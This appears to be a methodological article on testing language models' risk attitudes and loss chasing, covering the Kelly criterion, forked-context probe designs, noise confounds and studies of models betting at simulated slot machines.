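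Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm the worst violation in one order and second to last in the other. Position bias might explain some of the rankings as well as their instability. If the pairs always list the categories in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking, and the reverse ranking when the order is switched.

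Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking that was also consistent with a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so a ranking they report might not hold in either order alone. Fitting the utilities separately for each order would be enough to check this.

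Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to read the first-token probabilities, so their results apply to models that answer without reasoning first. The results also concern moral violations rather than gambles. The same tests can be used on an agent that reasons before it acts, but the numbers may differ.

### Reading the pattern

A tester with a hundred or more answers per question, kept separate by wording and order, can use the following table. Each diagnosis applies only if the pattern is larger than sampling error would produce.

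| Pattern in the data | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and pricing shares differ but lie on the same side of one half | Unequal noise is enough, though a small reversal remains possible | How much prices and choices each vary between calls |
| Shares lie on opposite sides of one half in most wordings, and each gamble's prices form one cluster | A reversal | Whether averages and medians agree, and which price is wrong, using a sure amount between them |
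| Shares lie on opposite sides only after pooling wordings | Wording changes the preferences or the noise | Each wording separately |
| Shares lie on opposite sides, but prices form separate clusters and agree with choices when the agent gives both in one call | A mixture of preferences | Forked contexts that start from the same written note |
| Three options violate strong stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality | A mixture, or one ranking with unequal noise | Which model better predicts pairs held back from the fit |
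| Three options violate the triangle inequality within one wording and order | Preferences that depend on the pair shown, which no fixed mixture explains | Whether the pattern survives new wordings and the opposite order |

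## Designing a test for risk attitudes that change over a sequence

To find a shift in risk attitude, a researcher has to compare choices from different points in a sequence, but other things may also have changed by the later points. The agent has won or lost money and seen more results, fewer rounds remain, and its context holds more text.

### Changing bets from an unchanging attitude

Suppose an agent can bet any part of its wealth on a coin that wins 60% of the time. A win pays an amount equal to the bet, and a loss costs the bet. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth (r = 1), it should bet the fraction f that maximises

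0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The maximum lies where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.20. The agent therefore bets 20 when it has 100, and 30 when it has 150. Its bet grows by half, but its risk attitude stays the same. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion. According to *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025), Thorp used it in the 1960s to size his blackjack bets in Las Vegas. A more cautious agent with r = 2 would bet about 10% of its wealth at every level of wealth.

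Dividing each bet by current wealth removes this effect but creates another. An agent that always bets 10 is betting 10% of its wealth when it has 100, 11.1% after one loss, and 20% after five losses in a row. A researcher who tracked only the ratio would report loss chasing, even though the agent's behavior had not changed. Tracking only the amount leads to the opposite error. The agent that bets 20% of its wealth goes from 20 to 16 after a loss, so it would seem to have become more cautious.

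Fixed bets can also come from a stable attitude. With the utility function −exp(−aw), the best bet on this coin doesn't depend on wealth, and at a = 0.02 it is always about 10. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Before claiming that an agent's risk attitude has changed, a researcher has to specify which kind of constancy she means, or ask questions in which wealth does not vary.

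An agent's bets can also grow as the end approaches, even if its aim stays the same. Suppose an agent wants the highest possible median for its final wealth and must bet the same fraction of its wealth in every remaining round. With five rounds of the 60% coin left, the median result is three wins, and the best fraction is 20%. With three rounds left, the median is two wins and the best fraction is 33%. With one round left, the median is one win, so the agent should bet everything. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) gives the general rule that the agent should bet as a Kelly gambler would if the chance of winning were the share of wins in the result it is aiming for.

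A goal in the prompt has a similar effect, as with the firm that needed $5,000 for its rent. It may also change how a model reasons about losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), all six models wrote more about recovering losses when the prompt gave them a goal. A long record of bets may also affect a model simply because of its length, or because the model copies the pattern of its earlier answers.

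### Learning the odds

An agent that chooses differently after a loss may have learned something from it. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, studied this kind of change in DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In each round the model chose between two planets, each of which could yield a gain or loss of 100 gold coins. At first one planet yielded a gain 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later the odds became equal or swapped, without announcement. They changed once the model had picked the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 rounds if it had not. The prompt included a warning that the better planet could change and a list of all earlier choices and results.

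Each model played 200 games of 250 rounds with the changes in a fixed order and another 200 with the changes in a random order. All three repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, DeepSeek switched planets 4% of the time and the other two switched 21% to 24%, compared with 50% for people. A low switching rate can be reasonable, since even the better planet lost a fifth of the time. But in the fixed order DeepSeek won only 84 of 250 rounds, while choosing by coin flip would have won 125 on average.

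Risk attitude can't explain why DeepSeek kept backing a losing planet, although a researcher who saw only that pattern might conclude that it was chasing its losses. Both planets paid the same amounts, so an agent that wants coins should choose the one it thinks more likely to win, whatever its attitude to risk, except when it is exploring. DeepSeek's persistence must come from its beliefs, from habit or from noise.

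Fitting a statistical model to the choices does not automatically show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model in which each planet has a value that rises after a win and falls after a loss, with a sensitivity parameter like α in the logit rule. For DeepSeek in the random order, the estimated sensitivity was 7.5 and the learning rate after wins was 0.14. When the model also updated the value of the planet DeepSeek had not chosen, the same data gave estimates of 2.5 and 0.52. Wang and colleagues warn that such parameters can reflect features of behaviour that the statistical model leaves out. The same can happen with a risk parameter. If losses make an agent more pessimistic about the odds and the analysis ignores its beliefs, the agent will seem to have become more risk-averse.

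### Growing wealth can hide an agent's attitude

The amounts an agent can win or lose are independent of its wealth in an additive gamble and proportional to its wealth in a multiplicative one. In *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, Price and Connaughton (2023) simulated agents that faced both kinds and found that additive gambles reveal less about the agents' risk preferences as the agents get richer.

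In one example, an agent chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of 10 or 100. A risk-neutral agent takes the sure amount if it is above 55. An agent with logarithmic utility has a lower threshold, which rises with its wealth.

| Wealth | Threshold with logarithmic utility | Threshold if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 55 |
| 100 | 48.3 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 54.0 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 54.9 | 55 |

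At a wealth of 100, offering a sure 50 separates the two agents, because the one with logarithmic utility takes it and the other gambles. At a wealth of 1,000 both gamble, so if the researcher ignores wealth, the logarithmic agent will seem to her to have grown bolder. Even if she accounts for wealth, she can learn little from the answers, since only a sure amount between 54 and 55 would still separate the agents. The noise in real answers would hide a difference that small.

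Multiplicative gambles avoid the problem. If a gamble multiplies the agent's wealth by either 1.1 or 2, the agent with logarithmic utility values it as much as a sure gain of 48.3%, and the risk-neutral agent as much as a sure gain of 55%, however rich they are. But over a long sequence, maximising expected wealth works best for additive gambles, while maximising the expected logarithm of wealth works best for multiplicative ones. An agent that moved from r = 0 to r = 1 when the gambles changed from additive to multiplicative might therefore have adapted sensibly. For this reason, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) estimated people's risk aversion separately for each kind of gamble.

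Price and Connaughton kept their simulated agents' wealth close to zero, where risk attitudes are easiest to tell apart. They set the risky option's average payoff slightly below zero, so that even the best strategy would not make an agent rich, and chose a range of sure payments on which the boldest and most cautious agents would often disagree. They also found that final wealth is a poor guide to risk attitude in a short game. Different agents' results overlapped more after 30 rounds than after 300, and some of the bolder agents did very well by luck.

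### Building the test

With a language model, the researcher can separate the questions that measure risk attitude from the bets that might change it. The agent goes through a series of wins and losses. At chosen points, the researcher forks the context and gives the copies the same small set of probe gambles. The probes never enter the original context, so they don't affect the agent's later choices.

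The first step is to design the probes. For the sales agent, each probe could offer a choice between a 50% chance of $1,000 and a sure amount, with the sure amount running from $150 to $500 in steps of $50. Each question would state that the money belongs to a separate account, which holds $1,000 and closes when the bet is settled. If the agent accepts this, its earlier results affect neither its wealth nor the number of rounds left, and no target applies to the bet. One or two extra questions in which one option is clearly better would show whether the agent is still reading carefully.

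The wording needs to leave little room for interpretation. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose system prompt tells the model that the listed outcomes cover every possibility, that the dollar amounts are changes to its wealth, and that it should return only the label of its choice. A test of drift can reuse those instructions, but it should vary the random seed, which the benchmark keeps fixed, because repeated calls with the same seed tend to return the same answer.

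Some pairs of gambles are bad tests of risk aversion even when they are clearly worded. For example, one gamble might pay $10 or $100 with equal probability, while another pays $10 half the time and otherwise pays $80 or $120 with equal probability. A moderately risk-averse agent prefers the first. An extremely risk-averse agent cares mostly about the worst outcome, which is $10 in both, so it is nearly indifferent and may choose the second almost half the time. More risk aversion would then produce riskier choices. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that the fault in such cases lies with the pair of gambles. They show that a choice between a gamble and a sure amount avoids this problem, because the premium an agent would give up for certainty always rises with its risk aversion.

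Next, the researcher writes the histories, scripting both the bets and their results. If the agent chose its own bets, the boldest runs would also have the largest wins and losses, and it would be hard to tell whether losses had changed the agent or boldness had led to more losses. Each history below starts with $100 and contains eight $10 bets, with four wins (W) and four losses (L).

| History | Order of results | Lowest and highest wealth | Final wealth |
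|---|---|---|---|
| Early wins | WWWWLLLL | $100, $140 | $100 |
| Early losses | LLLLWWWW | $60, $100 | $100 |
| Alternating, loss last | WLWLWLWL | $100, $110 | $100 |
| Alternating, win last | LWLWLWLW | $90, $100 | $100 |

All four histories end with the same wealth and the same number of wins. An agent that treats the bets as independent should learn the same thing about the odds from each. Comparing the first history with the third shows the effect of a losing streak, since both end in a loss. Comparing the two alternating histories mostly shows the effect of the last result. Repeating a pattern brings wealth back to $100 after 16 and 24 bets, so the researcher can fork the context at those points too, to look for a slower trend.

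A fifth context replaces the bets with neutral text of the same length in tokens, such as delivery records. If the agent's answers to the probes change as much after 24 delivery records as after 24 bets, the change may be due to the amount of text. It helps if the neutral text contains about as many numbers as the betting record, since figures and prose may affect a model differently.

The prompt should state the odds of every bet and say that they don't change. The script's four wins in eight give the agent little reason to doubt those odds, since a 60% coin produces four or fewer wins about 41% of the time. Some of the forked copies should still answer a question about the chance that the next bet will win, instead of a probe, because small changes in belief have large effects. With logarithmic utility, the best bet falls from 20% of wealth to 10% if the agent thinks the chance of winning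 has dropped from 60% to 55%, and to nothing at 50%.

A model may also report the odds correctly and then ignore them. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, OpenAI's older GPT-4o consistently bet on the more common type of box, but the share of its money that it bet hardly changed as the ratio of the two types went from 6:4 to 9:1. The size of a bet that barely responds to the odds is weak evidence of a model's attitude to risk. Adding a few probes with a 30% or 70% chance of winning would show whether the sales agent's choices respond to the odds.

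With 25 calls for each of the eight sure amounts, every context needs 200 calls at each fork. Five contexts and three forks make 3,000 calls, plus a few hundred for the questions about beliefs. The researcher should interleave the calls and rewrite the scripts with different customers and products, so that the result does not depend on the wording of one story. Because the agent in a scripted test reads about bets it did not choose, those losses may affect its choices less than its own would. A second experiment in which it places its own bets would show whether the effect persists, though the explanation would be less certain.

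### Estimating the attitude at each round

At each fork, the researcher estimates the agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble, C, and its sensitivity, α. If s is the sure amount, the logit rule gives

P(gamble at round t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_t(C_t − s))).

Since the stated wealth is always $1,000, each value of C corresponds to one value of r.

The researcher then compares three models of C. In the constant model, C is the same at every fork. In the trending model, C_t = C + bt, so it rises or falls steadily with the number of rounds, t. In the history-dependent model, C_t = C + cL_t, where L_t could be the number of losses in the last four bets. After eight bets, L is 4 for the early wins, 0 for the early losses and 2 for both alternating histories. The trending model predicts the same certainty equivalent for all four histories, while the history-dependent model predicts that it varies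 with L. If the agent had placed its own bets and steadily lost money, losses would have risen with the round number, and the two models would have been hard to tell apart.

Models with more parameters always fit the existing data at least as well, so the researcher should compare models by how well they predict answers that were not used to fit them. The researcher should hold back entire histories, since a model fitted to half the answers from one history can predict the other half without capturing anything general about losses.

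All three models have to let the sensitivity α vary between forks, because a change in noise can be mistaken for a change in risk aversion. In the earlier example, which used one pair of options, a fall in α made an agent look bolder. With a list of sure amounts, the direction of the error depends on which amounts are listed. Suppose money is measured in hundreds of dollars and the agent values the gamble at $333 throughout, but α falls from 5 to 1 after a loss.

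| Sure amounts offered | Gambles before the loss | Gambles after the loss | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350, $400, $450, $500 | 9% | 30% | Bolder |
| $150, $200, $250, $300 | 96% | 73% | More cautious |
| All eight | 52% | 52% | None |

The agent prefers every sure amount on the first list to the gamble, so its mistakes can only increase the number of times it chooses the gamble. On the second list it always prefers the gamble, so mistakes can only reduce that number. When the list contains all eight amounts, the two kinds of error cancel out, although they would cancel less completely if the certainty equivalent were near one end of the list.

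The same problem has misled researchers who study people. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, gave a large sample of Danes choice tasks, some in which random answers would look like more risk aversion and some in which they would look like less. Depending on the task, people with higher cognitive ability seemed either more or less risk-averse. The researchers concluded that ability was related to random choice, and that its apparent link with risk aversion might be spurious. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, reached a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis, and pointed out that any treatment that makes people less attentive could be mistaken for one that changes their preferences. A long and eventful betting record might affect a language model in the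 same way.

Estimating the noise can change the interpretation of a large difference in behaviour. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared several versions of GPT and found that gambling increased across the generations. Estimated risk aversion did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.074), but loss aversion, noise and a general pull towards gambling did. The p-value is too close to the usual threshold to conclude that risk aversion was the same in every version, but the results show that counting gambles would have been a poor way to measure risk aversion.

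Forcing the noise to be equal can distort the estimates. When Keffert and Schweizer used a standard model of this kind to reanalyse data from an earlier experiment, assuming equal noise for everyone compressed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. Letting the noise differ gave estimates mostly in line with those from better-behaved models. In a test of drift, the same assumption could hide a real change between rounds.

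Comparing rounds with different stakes is unsafe even with separate noise terms. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) describes two people, Anne, with r = 0.8, and Bob, who is less risk-averse, with r = 0.3, but makes noisier choices. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, the standard model predicts that Anne will take the sure amount 62% of the time and Bob 65%, so Anne now gambles more often than Bob even though she is more risk-averse. Tripling the stakes multiplies differences in utility by about 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so noise affects Bob's choices much less than before.

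If Anne and Bob were the same agent before and after a winning streak that tripled its stakes, the estimates could put its two risk attitudes in the wrong order. Sung and Wincelberg prove that under constant relative risk aversion, some pair of gambles always produces such a reversal, for any noise model in a very broad class. They recommend other utility functions, including mixtures of two functions from the same family. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a utility index that is linear in the risk-aversion parameter, so raising the parameter always moves the comparison in one direction. The fixed probes are a simpler precaution because their amounts never change.

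Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without an assumption about the noise, but show that people's response times can sometimes replace that assumption. A commercial model's response time depends partly on how busy the provider is, so the length of its reasoning might be a better measure. A researcher would first need to check that the reasoning gets longer as the options get closer in value. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster show that the scores a model assigns to the labels A and B can directly measure how much it favours one option, with no sampling error.

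### Preferences that wander

In the trending and history-dependent models, risk attitudes follow a definite course. They could also drift randomly, changing little from day to day but noticeably over a month. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, extended the true-and-error model to cover this. Their Markov true-and-error model combines a decision rule, a random process that changes the rule's parameters between sessions, and a chance of error in every answer. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

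In one example, a person ranks three gambles: A pays $100 with a 50% chance, B pays $92 with a 58% chance and C pays $84 with a 66% chance. A parameter γ governs how she weighs the probabilities. She ranks the gambles A > B > C at γ = 0.50, B > A > C at 0.55, B > C > A at 0.60 and C > B > A at 0.65. Between sessions, γ can move only to a neighbouring value. She therefore moves in small steps from favouring the largest prize to favouring the best odds, and her preferences are consistent at every moment.

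As in the original true-and-error model, two different answers to the same question within a session mean an error. Between sessions, they can mean an error or a real change in preference. Suppose a respondent has two possible preferences, makes errors 10% of the time, and has a 10% chance of switching preference from each session to the next. The chance that the respondent's true preference differs from the original d sessions later is (1 − 0.8^d)/2. The table compares the resulting disagreements with those from three other processes.

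| True preference | Same session | 1 session apart | 5 apart | 10 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Wanders gradually | 18% | 24% | 40% | 47% |
| Picked at random each session | 18% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picked at random for each answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the wandering preference produces more reversals at longer gaps between answers. A wandering preference and one picked at random each session would both give each option half the choices in the long run, so the overall share of choices can't distinguish them. The researcher has to record when each answer was given.

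Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, looked for this pattern in 22 people over 30 sessions each. They faced every choice twice per session, or 60 times in all. The gambles had three equally likely prizes. One choice, for example, was between a sure 10 pounds and a gamble that paid 15, 15 or 3. For 21 of the 22 people, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and the correlation was statistically significant for 15. Of the other seven participants, four gave answers that a single unchanging set of preferences could explain. Birnbaum also fitted the true-and-error model to each person separately and found evidence of changing preferences in 14 people.

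This is good evidence that many people's answers are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, but weaker evidence that their preferences wander at random. Someone who learned from practice, or who changed her mind once halfway through, would also show more reversals at longer gaps. The gambles also tested whether people's choices were circular, so a change in preference was not necessarily a change in risk aversion.

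### What counts as a session for a language model

For a person, a session is a period short enough that her preferences are unlikely to change. Time alone doesn't change a language model, because its weights stay the same between calls unless the provider replaces them. An agent's state carries over from one decision to the next through its text, including its conversation, notes and saved memory. So the natural equivalent of a session is a saved context, meaning one run of the agent stopped at one round. Instead of asking a question twice in a session, the tester asks it once in each of two forked copies of that context. Later rounds of the same run take the place of later sessions.

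When the history is scripted, the agent's risk attitude can't drift differently from one run to another. Every run has exactly the same text at round 8, so the probability of gambling must also be the same, apart from any changes on the provider's side. To test for drift, the researcher has to let the agent write part of the history. She could start 50 runs with the same wins and losses but have the agent add a short note on its strategy after every bet. At rounds 8, 16 and 24, she would fork each run and put every probe to two copies.

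If reversals became more common between distant rounds, the agent's attitude might be drifting separately in each run, or it might be shifting in the same direction in all 50 runs as the losses or the text built up. We can't rerun the month with a person to find out which, but a researcher can compare the agent's answers from different runs at the same round. Two copies from different runs would disagree more often than two copies from the same run if each run had drifted separately, but not if a common trend were the only cause.

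As with other tests that use forked contexts, only the part of an attitude that the text preserves can show up as drift.

The sales agent keeps a memory file from one day to the next, so a session could be a working day. Each night the firm would save the agent's full state, run the eight probes on copies, and start the next morning from the untouched original. After a month it could check whether answers from neighbouring nights agreed more often than answers from weeks apart, and whether the certainty equivalent had changed after bad days or only as the memory file grew.

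## How language models bet after wins and losses

Most tests of loss chasing in language models use predictions based on experiments with people. Those experiments have produced conflicting results about what people do after a loss, so it matters which human pattern a model is supposed to match.

### What people do after gains and losses

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found that people in experiments with real money took more risk after a gain. They called this the house money effect, because winning gamblers seem to treat their winnings as the casino's money. According to *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people in these experiments usually became more cautious after a loss, except when a gamble offered a chance to win the loss back. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*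 reports that people betting on horse races also made riskier bets after gains and played safe after losses. They liked to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to make riskier bets.

Other studies found that people take more risk after losses. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, explained the conflict by separating open losses from settled ones. A loss is open until the money changes hands, as when a share has fallen in price but its owner has not sold it. People took more risk after an open loss and less after a settled one.

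Prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point, can produce this pattern. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth √x to a person, and a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x. She has lost $100 and can now take an even bet to win or lose another $100. If the first loss is still open, she counts it together with the new bet. Declining is worth −2√100 = −20, while accepting gives her an even chance of 0 or −2√200, which averages about −14, so she bets. If the first loss is settled, she starts again from zero. Declining is worth 0 and accepting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so she declines.

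The software firm's sales agent returns its money every night, so its $600 loss on Tuesday was settled by Wednesday morning. According to Imas's account, a person would have become more cautious after such a loss, but the agent switched to the risky campaign.

The effect also depends on the shape of the gamble. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) extended the finding to gains, but found the effect only in gambles with a small chance of a large prize. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) used gambles of the opposite shape, in which the rare outcome is a bad one. People took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the outcome was open or settled. Slot machines offer occasional large wins, and losses stay open while the player keeps playing, so the human evidence predicts loss chasing.

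### Six models at a slot machine

Seungpil Lee and three colleagues tested six models on such a machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. "Addiction" here describes a pattern of bets and does not imply that a model feels craving. Each game started with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. The model could stop at any time, and otherwise it played until its money ran out.

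In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a bet between $5 and $100. The researchers tested each betting rule with 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each pairing of betting rule and prompt, for a total of 19,200 games across all models.

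| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets than when they made fixed $10 bets, but the fixed bets also made bankruptcy harder to reach. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the average $10 game ended before that in every model. Earlier losses also don't explain some of the bankruptcies with chosen bets, since about two-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's came from a single large first bet.

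Evidence of loss chasing must come from how bets change between rounds. After a loss, the share of its balance that a model wagered rose by an average of 58% when it could choose the amount, compared with 10% when the bet was fixed at $10. After a win, the share rose by 28% when the model could choose and could not rise when the bet was fixed. These differences persisted through streaks of up to five wins or losses.

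The averages count every fall in the share as zero, which makes random variation look like escalation. Suppose an agent tosses a coin each round to decide whether to bet 10% or 20% of its balance. Its share doubles a quarter of the time, halves a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays the same. If falls count as zero, the average rise is 25% after both wins and losses. The 28% after wins could therefore be mostly noise. Noise alone doesn't explain the larger figure after losses, but part of it arises because an unchanged bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. Lee and colleagues accordingly treat the measure as exposure to risk rather than pure escalation. A better test of chasing would average the falls along with the rises and compare bets made at the same balance.

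The models' written reasoning is consistent with their bets. In five of the six models, words about recovering losses appeared 5 to 18 percentage points more often after a loss when the model could choose its bet. This evidence is also imperfect, because it comes from a keyword search, and searching for "recover" picks up warnings too. In one game, GPT-4.1-mini noted the temptation to recover its losses with a larger bet but warned that this could use up its money.

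### Matching the bets

To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues gave both betting rules the same maximum. Under one rule the model had to bet the maximum or stop, and under the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Three commercial models played with all five additions in the prompt. Their average bankruptcy rate was higher when they could choose the amount, by 7 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37 points at $30, 22 at $50 and 45 at $70.

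Much of this gap comes from whether the model kept playing. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet $70, it placed a bet in only 36% of games and always stopped after its first loss. When it could choose any bet up to $70, it bet in every game, always bet again after a first loss, and went bankrupt 40% of the time, although its average bet was $21. Gemini 2.5 Flash played every game under both rules with the same $70 limit, so its gap cannot come from willingness to start. When it could choose, it bet less per round ($48 rather than $65) but played about twice as many rounds, and it went bankrupt in 62% of games rather than 20%.

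A further experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B one extra freedom at a time.

| Rule | Went bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | $68 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $37 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $31 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31 | 15.1 |

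The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its bet, but raising the maximum bet to $100 did not increase bankruptcies further. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting is dangerous because it lets the model chase a loss by choosing a new stake.

But a model that can revise its bet can also lower it, which may keep it playing. After losing $37 out of $100, a model that must bet $37 again may prefer to stop, whereas one that can bet $10 may continue. Continuing to play is enough to cause most of the damage, even if the model never raises its bet. An agent that bet a third of its starting money every round and never stopped would go bankrupt within 15 rounds about 69% of the time. So the experiment shows that Llama failed to stop when it could adjust its bets. To show that losses made it bolder, we would need to compare its bets after losses and wins at the same balance.

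### Targets the models set themselves

In a second game, each round offered a safe exit and three gambles. For the two open-weight models, the gambles were a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times and a 10% chance of 9 times. Each loses 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the 10% gamble adds risk but no expected return. The commercial models had a similar menu, in which the safest and riskiest gambles also had the same expected loss. The six models played 9,600 games in total.

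Prompting the models to set a target raised bankruptcy from about 19% to 36% and the riskiest gamble's share of choices from 26–32% to 38–42%. The effect of a target ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 4 for Llama and nearly zero for Gemma. An instruction to maximise reward had no clear effect on bankruptcy in this game. The figures for the riskiest gamble are less reliable than the bankruptcy rates because many GPT replies hit their length limit before giving a decision, and the program then counted the last option mentioned as the choice. Among GPT replies that stated a decision, the riskiest gamble's share was much lower, but still rose from about 5% to 20% or more with a target.

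Taking more risk to reach a target can be sensible even if the agent's aim never changes, as with the firm that had to make its rent. Suppose a model has $100 and wants $140. If it bets $50 on the 50% gamble, it reaches $140 immediately half the time and may still recover if it loses. With $10 bets, it reaches $140 only about a third of the time, because it loses an average of 10% of each bet and has to make many more bets. The model may therefore be taking the extra risk because it is following the instruction.

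Raising the target during the game is harder to defend. Counting only targets stated outright, models did this in 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction and almost never without it. The commercial models also did it more often with the instruction when the researchers counted only increases made after the model had reached its old target. A model that raises its target after reaching it is no longer using the target to decide when to stop. However, the instruction may invite such changes. An example slot machine prompt from after five rounds of play still includes the instruction to set a target, which the model could read as a request for a new one.

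### Risk attitude, misunderstanding or obedience

A risk-neutral or risk-averse agent that understands the slot machine should stop immediately, because every bet loses money on average. This makes the game a poor way to measure changes in risk attitude. If a loss halved an agent's risk aversion from r = 2 to r = 1, the agent should still refuse every bet, so the game would not detect the change. An agent that does bet may enjoy risk, but it may also have misjudged the odds or taken "you are playing a slot machine" as a request to play. The basic prompt gave neither the chance of winning nor the payout, so a small bet or two could also be a reasonable way to learn them.

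In the four models Lee and colleagues analysed, among prompts with equal numbers of additions, bankruptcy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt gave both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout. Not knowing the odds therefore explains only a small part of the losses. Without matching for the number of additions, prompts with both figures led to more bankruptcy than the others, because they tended to contain more additions. Bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five.

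A model may have the figures without working out what they imply, so the researchers added a statement that the game has negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. When the models could choose their own bets up to $70, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The statement removed nearly all the bankruptcies for Gemini and Gemma, which suggests that they had not drawn this conclusion themselves or had not treated making money as the goal. Llama's 47% is better evidence of a tendency that persists despite the explanation, although a model that small may simply follow advice poorly.

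The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, even without the advice. With all five additions in the prompt, they had gone bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games at the same $70 maximum. The same model can thus go bankrupt often or never depending on its instructions, so a bankruptcy rate describes a model in a particular configuration.

Other controls rule out some simpler explanations. Llama's gap between fixed and chosen bets was stable across four sampling temperatures. Models might also copy a pattern of escalating bets from their context, so Lee and colleagues put a sample game in the prompt, played either cautiously or with rising bets. The bankruptcy rate changed clearly in only one of six comparisons between commercial models, rising from 21% to 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That comparison was confounded by an error in the sample games, which overstated the balance after a win,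 and by more in the game with rising bets.

None of the controls tests whether the results apply to current models. The study used six models, all small or budget ones released in 2024 or 2025, and the open-weight ones have only 8 and 9 billion parameters.

### Open and settled losses

A slot machine session contains only open losses, but Walsh and Barkett (2026) also asked about settled ones in *Representation Without Control*. They gave 25 models short scenarios about an earlier gain or loss, then asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs for the next session and a preferred slot-machine risk level from 1 to 5. The models produced 54,450 responses across 11 kinds of outcome.

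The models' answers depended on the earlier outcome, but differently from people's. After large open losses, wagers and preferred risk both rose, as Imas would predict. But small open losses lowered the wager, and open gains lowered the wager while mostly raising the preferred risk. If wagers and preferred risk measured a single risk attitude, they should have moved together. Larger settled losses also led to larger wagers, whereas people become more cautious after settled losses.

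That contrast with people is weaker than it sounds because Walsh and Barkett used different baselines. They compared open outcomes with breaking even, but larger settled losses with a small settled loss. The comparison can't show whether a settled loss makes a model bolder than no loss, or bolder than an open loss of the same size. The rise might also come from the numbers themselves, since mentioning a large sum could prompt a large answer. Repeating the scenarios with an irrelevant sum, such as the price of the hotel, would test for this. Pooling 25 models could also hide different patterns among them.

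Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text at each layer of a language model. The researchers averaged the layer 18 activations for 756 scenarios with open outcomes and for 756 matching ones with settled outcomes, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The settled scenario scored higher along this direction in 91% of new pairs, so the distinction between open and settled outcomes could be read from the model's activations.

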